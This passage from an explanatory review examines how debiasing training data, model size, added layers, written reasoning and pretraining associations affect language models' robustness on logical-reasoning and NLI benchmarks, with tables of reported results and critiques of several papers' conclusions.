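They then fine-tuned several models on the original and the debiased data and tested them on examples where the usual cues fail. The "hard" sets contain only examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. HANS contains sentence pairs in which overlapping words suggest the wrong label, and the adversarial suite combines seven other tests. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from using the debiased data.

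| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 2.48 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| MNLI-hard, matched | 2.56 | 1.40 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| MNLI-hard, mismatched | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| HANS | 8.21 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| Adversarial suite | 3.1 | 2.26 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 1.13 |

Better models have fewer errors left to correct, but this explains only part of the decline, because the share of errors that debiased data removed also fell. On average, that share was about 13 per cent for BERT-base, 11 per cent for RoBERTa-base and 7 per cent for each of the other two models.

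Size alone doesn't explain the decline. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both have 12 layers and differ mainly in their pretraining, yet the average gain was 3.8 points for BERT-base and 2.3 for RoBERTa-base. ALBERT-xxlarge has fewer parameters than RoBERTa-large because its layers share the same parameters. RoBERTa is the only family tested at two sizes, and its gain fell by almost half from the base model to the large one.

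Some of the gain may come from extra data. The debiased SNLI has 928,000 examples, compared with 549,000 in the original, and the debiased MNLI is nearly twice as large as the original. Unlike Vompa and Tammet in their tests of r2, Wu and colleagues did not control for this. If the extra examples helped, the decline might be partly because better pretrained models need fewer examples.

The results for the larger models are also less certain. RoBERTa-large's gain on HANS is less than twice its standard error over five runs, and Wu and colleagues ran ALBERT-xxlarge only once. All four models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so the trend may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

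### Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters

In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (2025), Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues tested eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the models still lost accuracy when the generator changed, even on problems that need at most three steps. This suggests that those models had not fully learned the rules of logic from biased data, so debiasing could still improve them.

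Each premise is either a single statement or two statements joined by "or", and any statement can contain "not". For example:

- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
- Alice is not timid.

The first two premises together imply "Alice is sincere or Alice is timid", and adding the third implies "Alice is sincere". The model has to answer, with only yes or no, whether a hypothesis such as this one follows from the premises.

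To make the training data, Ariyani and colleagues used a method they call SAT, which adds random premises one at a time and uses a solver to discard any that contradict earlier ones. It produced 100,000 training problems, split equally across depths 0 to 3, with equal numbers of yes and no answers at each depth. Depth therefore doesn't predict the label, although it does in RP. The number of premises probably still predicts it, for the same reason that the number of rules does in RP.

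They tested the models on new SAT problems and on simplified RP and LP problems in which every rule has one condition. A rule such as "if hesitant, then spiky" becomes "Alice is not hesitant or Alice is spiky", so the test problems use the same kinds of sentence as the training problems. The table shows percentage accuracy at depth 3.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | SAT | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
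| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Ministral | 8 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral | 7 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 97.6 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The three models with 8 billion parameters scored highest on LP, and the smallest model scored lowest. But Qwen2.5 scored below two models about half its size, so size alone doesn't determine the result. All eight models scored similarly on SAT, so those scores didn't predict the 29-point gap between Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 on LP. With 250 test problems at each depth, the standard error is about one point for scores near 98 per cent and three points for scores near 70, so random variation in the test problems can't explain a gap that large. The gap could still vary from one training run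 to another.

BERT-base scored 96.0 per cent on LP at depth 3 after training on RP, higher than six of these eight models. The comparison is unfair to the larger models because BERT's training used rules of the same form as those in its test, made 20 passes through the data and adjusted all its parameters. Ariyani and colleagues made a single pass and used QLoRA, which leaves the pretrained parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Still, the comparison shows that a few billion more parameters don't make up for differences in training.

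### Sensitivity to the order and wording of premises

Ariyani and colleagues found two differences between SAT and the other two test sets, RP and LP. LP problems sometimes repeat a premise. RP and LP also put all the single statements, which serve as facts, at the end of the list, whereas SAT mixes them in with the other premises.

They changed these properties in the test problems without changing any correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1, one of the two best models, averaged over all depths.

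| Change to the test problems | SAT | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Premises shuffled | 98.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Facts first | 97.7 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Ten duplicates added at the end | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Facts first and ten duplicates added | 97.3 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Moving the facts to the start of the list lowered Llama-3.1's scores on RP and LP by almost ten points. Its near-perfect scores on these sets therefore depended partly on where the generators happened to put the facts.

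The duplicates, too, may lower accuracy mainly by moving the facts. RP and LP problems have fewer than three facts on average, so most of the ten copies are "or" premises, and adding them at the end leaves the facts in the middle. When the facts were already at the start, adding duplicates made no difference on RP and raised accuracy on LP by almost four points. Inserting the copies before the facts would separate the effect of duplication from the effect of moving the facts.

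Changing the training data reduced both problems but did not eliminate them. After Ariyani and colleagues added up to ten duplicates to each training problem, duplicates in the test problems did less harm but still lowered accuracy on LP. In another version of the training data, they used four arrangements of the facts equally often for each depth and label. The differences between arrangements shrank, but accuracy on LP at depth 3 fell. As with debiasing, reducing one known weakness did not make the model reliable in general.

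Ariyani and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts. Their results show that the models had not learned to apply the rules exactly, but they don't identify a statistical shortcut, because nothing in the results suggests that the position of the facts predicts the label in the training data. A model could learn a mostly sound method that works less well when the facts come first.

Changing the wording did even more harm. New names and adjectives made almost no difference to Llama-3.1, but writing "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" as "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful" lowered its accuracy at depth 3 from 97.6 to 76.0 per cent on SAT, and from 98.0 to 60.8 per cent on LP. The model had surely read many "if" sentences in pretraining, but what it learned from fine-tuning depended heavily on the word "or".

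None of the training sets in these experiments kept the link between depth and label, so the experiments can't show how much balancing helped. They do show that models of this size still have room to improve.

### Larger T5 models and balanced labels

Earlier experiments with T5 suggest that model size helps with some logical changes but not others. The dataset *RobustLR*, filtered to remove several count-based cues, has two kinds of test. A contrast test makes a small edit that can change the answer. Given the fact p and the rule "p gives q", the statement q is True. If the rule becomes "p and t give q", the answer is Unknown, and adding the fact t makes it True again. An equivalence test rewrites the rules without changing their meaning, so the answer stays the same.

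The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for T5 models fine-tuned on the same data. The human scores come from three computer science students who each answered a sample of the questions.

| | Familiar problems | Contrast tests | Equivalence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (0.77 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Humans | – | 0.88 | 0.91 |

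The larger models did better on the contrast tests even though they had learned the training task slightly less well. They did slightly worse on the equivalence tests, perhaps for that reason. The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter model for only two passes through the data, so longer training might have raised its scores.

*RobustLR* also balances its labels more strictly. Because its problems include negation, every set of facts and rules can have exactly as many True statements as False ones. RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on a version of the data with only these two labels, scored 0.83 on the contrast tests and 0.86 on the equivalence tests, about 15 points below its score on familiar problems. The paper concludes that the model fails to learn the logical operators robustly even when the training set has no statistical cues.

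That conclusion is too strong, because exact balance only makes it impossible to predict the label from the facts and rules alone. The number of rules becomes useless as a cue, but a cue can also involve the statement in question. The strongest cue in Vompa and Tammet's RP data, for example, was how many rules conclude the statement. The experiment does show that a model can still fail when the total number of rules doesn't help it predict the label. RoBERTa-Large's contrast score was much lower, at 0.47, when the data included the label Unknown, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of balancing, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing between three.

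### Adding layers

Adding layers is another way to enlarge a model, and it gives the model more steps to follow a chain of rules before it answers. Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers in their small transformers from 8 to 128. They used r2 to weaken the cues and trained the models on both answers and written traces. The table shows percentage accuracy on LP for problems with up to 30 predicates. Training included problems of depth 6 or less.

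| Layers | Direct answer, depth 0–6 | Written trace, depth 0–6 | Direct answer, depth 7–12 | Written trace, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With enough layers, direct answers became as accurate as written traces at the depths used in training. Vompa and Tammet counted the two as equally accurate only if direct answers came within one percentage point of written traces at each of these depths and stayed there with more layers. On LP this took 48 layers. On problems deeper than those in training, written traces were still more accurate at 128 layers.

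The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. By the dimensions Vompa and Tammet give, the 128-layer model has about 34 million parameters, less than a third as many as BERT-base. The widest eight-layer model they tried had about as many parameters as the 128-layer model but scored only 90.6 per cent on LP. Training the original eight-layer model for four times as long raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

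Another experiment replaced the eight different layers with a single layer applied eight times. This model has far fewer parameters, but it scored 95.9 per cent on LP, compared with 89.1 for the ordinary version (averages of three runs, both with a feed-forward stage). Forward chaining repeats a single operation, and forcing the network to do the same apparently makes that operation easier to learn. The advantage disappeared on problems deeper than those in training, where both versions scored 63.4 per cent.

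Adding layers did not help models learn long chains from answers alone, without the written traces. These models scored 65.6 per cent on LP with 8 layers, 53.9 per cent with 16 and 61.6 per cent with 32. The 16-layer model had not learned even its training task.

Vompa and Tammet also looked for signs of the method the deeper models had learned. They tested whether a simple readout of the network's internal numbers could identify provable predicates, including those that were only intermediate steps. The readout became more accurate as the number of layers grew. This is consistent with forward chaining, but a readout can recover information that the model doesn't use to reach its answer.

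All the models in this series trained on data with r2, so they can't show whether r2 matters less as models get deeper. Its gain of about seven or eight points comes from eight-layer models. A 24-layer model might reach 99 per cent on LP with the cues left in, or it might learn to use them more effectively. Training one on data without r2 would partly answer the question, and by Vompa and Tammet's account of training times, it should take only a day or two on one graphics card.

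### Direct answers and written reasoning

Large models can do much better on these problems when they write out their reasoning than when they answer directly. Vompa and Tammet tested open models of about 30 billion parameters on RP and LP without fine-tuning them. The prompt explained forward chaining and gave one example. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy on LP fell to about 50 per cent from depth 2 onwards, and accuracy on RP fell below 70 per cent beyond depth 2. Qwen 3 stayed above 90 per cent on both when it could write out its steps, but another model, Granite, did poorly either way.

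These models had not trained on SimpleLogic, so they could not have learned the cues in RP. Their direct answers were poor because they couldn't do enough of the reasoning before the first word of the answer. Debiasing a fine-tuning set would not by itself remove that limit.

Ariyani and colleagues found a similar contrast on their three-step problems, again without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy at depth 3, in per cent.

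| Model and prompt | SAT | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 76.8 | 57.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.2 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, written reasoning | 63.6 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| o3-mini, standard prompt | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini, told to explain its steps | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

OpenAI's o3-mini reasons step by step before it answers, even when the prompt asks only for yes or no, so neither of its rows shows direct answers. With the standard prompt, its lowest score on any test at any depth was 98.0 per cent. When told to explain its steps, it never scored below 99.2 per cent, which is two mistakes in 250 problems.

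Written reasoning helped GPT-4o on LP but slightly lowered its scores at depth 3 on the other two sets. DeepSeek's model, which also reasoned in writing, did no better than guessing on LP, although it has the same number of parameters as the fine-tuned Llama-3.1, which scored 98.0 per cent with direct answers. Part of the difference between these models and o3-mini must come from how well they had learned to reason in writing.

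Ariyani and colleagues examined o3-mini's few remaining mistakes and think the adjectives caused them. The model treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property, and "lively" and "listless" as opposites, although all adjectives in the puzzles are meant to be unrelated. SIP-BART, a far smaller model, made similar mistakes with synonyms.

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models, and GPT-5 solved all of Roy and colleagues' puzzles. Once a model gets nearly everything right, removing cues from its training data can't raise its score much, so puzzles the size of SimpleLogic are too easy to show whether debiasing would help a current reasoning model. They could still show whether it helps when that model answers without reasoning first.

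Reasoning models like o3-mini owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Vompa and Tammet tried two forms of it, GRPO and FlowRL, on their own small models, which had already learned to write traces from RP data with r2. Each model made eight attempts at a problem and received a reward for a correct answer, in some versions with small bonuses for correct steps. GRPO left accuracy on LP about the same, while FlowRL lowered it on deeper problems because the models missed deductions. In this setting, rewarding correct answers didn't make up for what the models had failed to learn from the examples. These models had only a few million parameters and no pretraining, so the results may not apply to large models.

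Some evidence also suggests that larger models benefit more from better training data. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025), Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters learned to write formal proofs in a strict notation. Template Transformation, a method of transforming the training examples, improved the larger model's accuracy by 20 to 25 per cent, mainly on shorter proofs, but had little effect on the smaller one. With it, the larger model reached 98 per cent accuracy at depth 7 and the smaller one reached 52 per cent.

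Wu and colleagues found the reverse pattern. The two findings needn't conflict, because the transformation adds variety and doesn't target a particular cue. The 1-billion-parameter model may also have been too weak at the task to benefit, just as BERT gained nothing from debiasing on tasks it couldn't learn. If so, better data would most help models that can learn the task but haven't mastered it, and the size of those models would depend on how hard the task is.

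### Cues from pretraining

Larger models also have associations from pretraining that no change to a logic dataset can remove. For example, if smoking and lung cancer often appeared together in a model's pretraining data, that association may influence its answer to a question that depends only on the stated premises. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) presents a method intended to keep such associations from affecting the answer.

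Their method works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces each with a placeholder.
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder.
3. The model trains on the rewritten problem, the reasoning and the answer.

New problems go through the same rewriting before they reach the model. Gui and Ji report that models of about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, did better than larger models and models given ordinary fine-tuning. The tests used both familiar and changed problems from two benchmarks, CLadder for causal questions and PrOntoQA for deductions.

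They justify the method with a formula. Let X be the problem as written, e the events it mentions, s its logical structure and Y the answer. If the answer depends only on the structure, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X) × P(e | X, s)

where the sum runs over all e and s. Gui and Ji locate the bias in the last factor and argue that random letters remove it. But for any given s, the probabilities P(e | X, s) add up to 1 whether or not the letters are random, so this factor disappears from the sum in either case. The bias is more likely to enter through P(s | X), if the model misjudges the structure of a problem because of what its words usually mean. Random letters could well prevent that, so the method is plausible even though the formula doesn't support it.

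GPT-4o-mini also rewrites the test problems, which complicates the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Rewriting removes misleading associations, but it also gives the smaller model simpler text to read. Giving the same rewritten test problems to a model fine-tuned on the original wording would help show how much of the gain comes from training.

SimpleLogic already avoids most associations of this kind by choosing its adjectives at random, but the mistakes with "podgy" and "overweight" show that some remain. Replacing the adjectives with letters should prevent those mistakes, but it would leave the number of rules, the number of facts and every other structural cue unchanged. A large model fine-tuned on RP could therefore still learn those cues.
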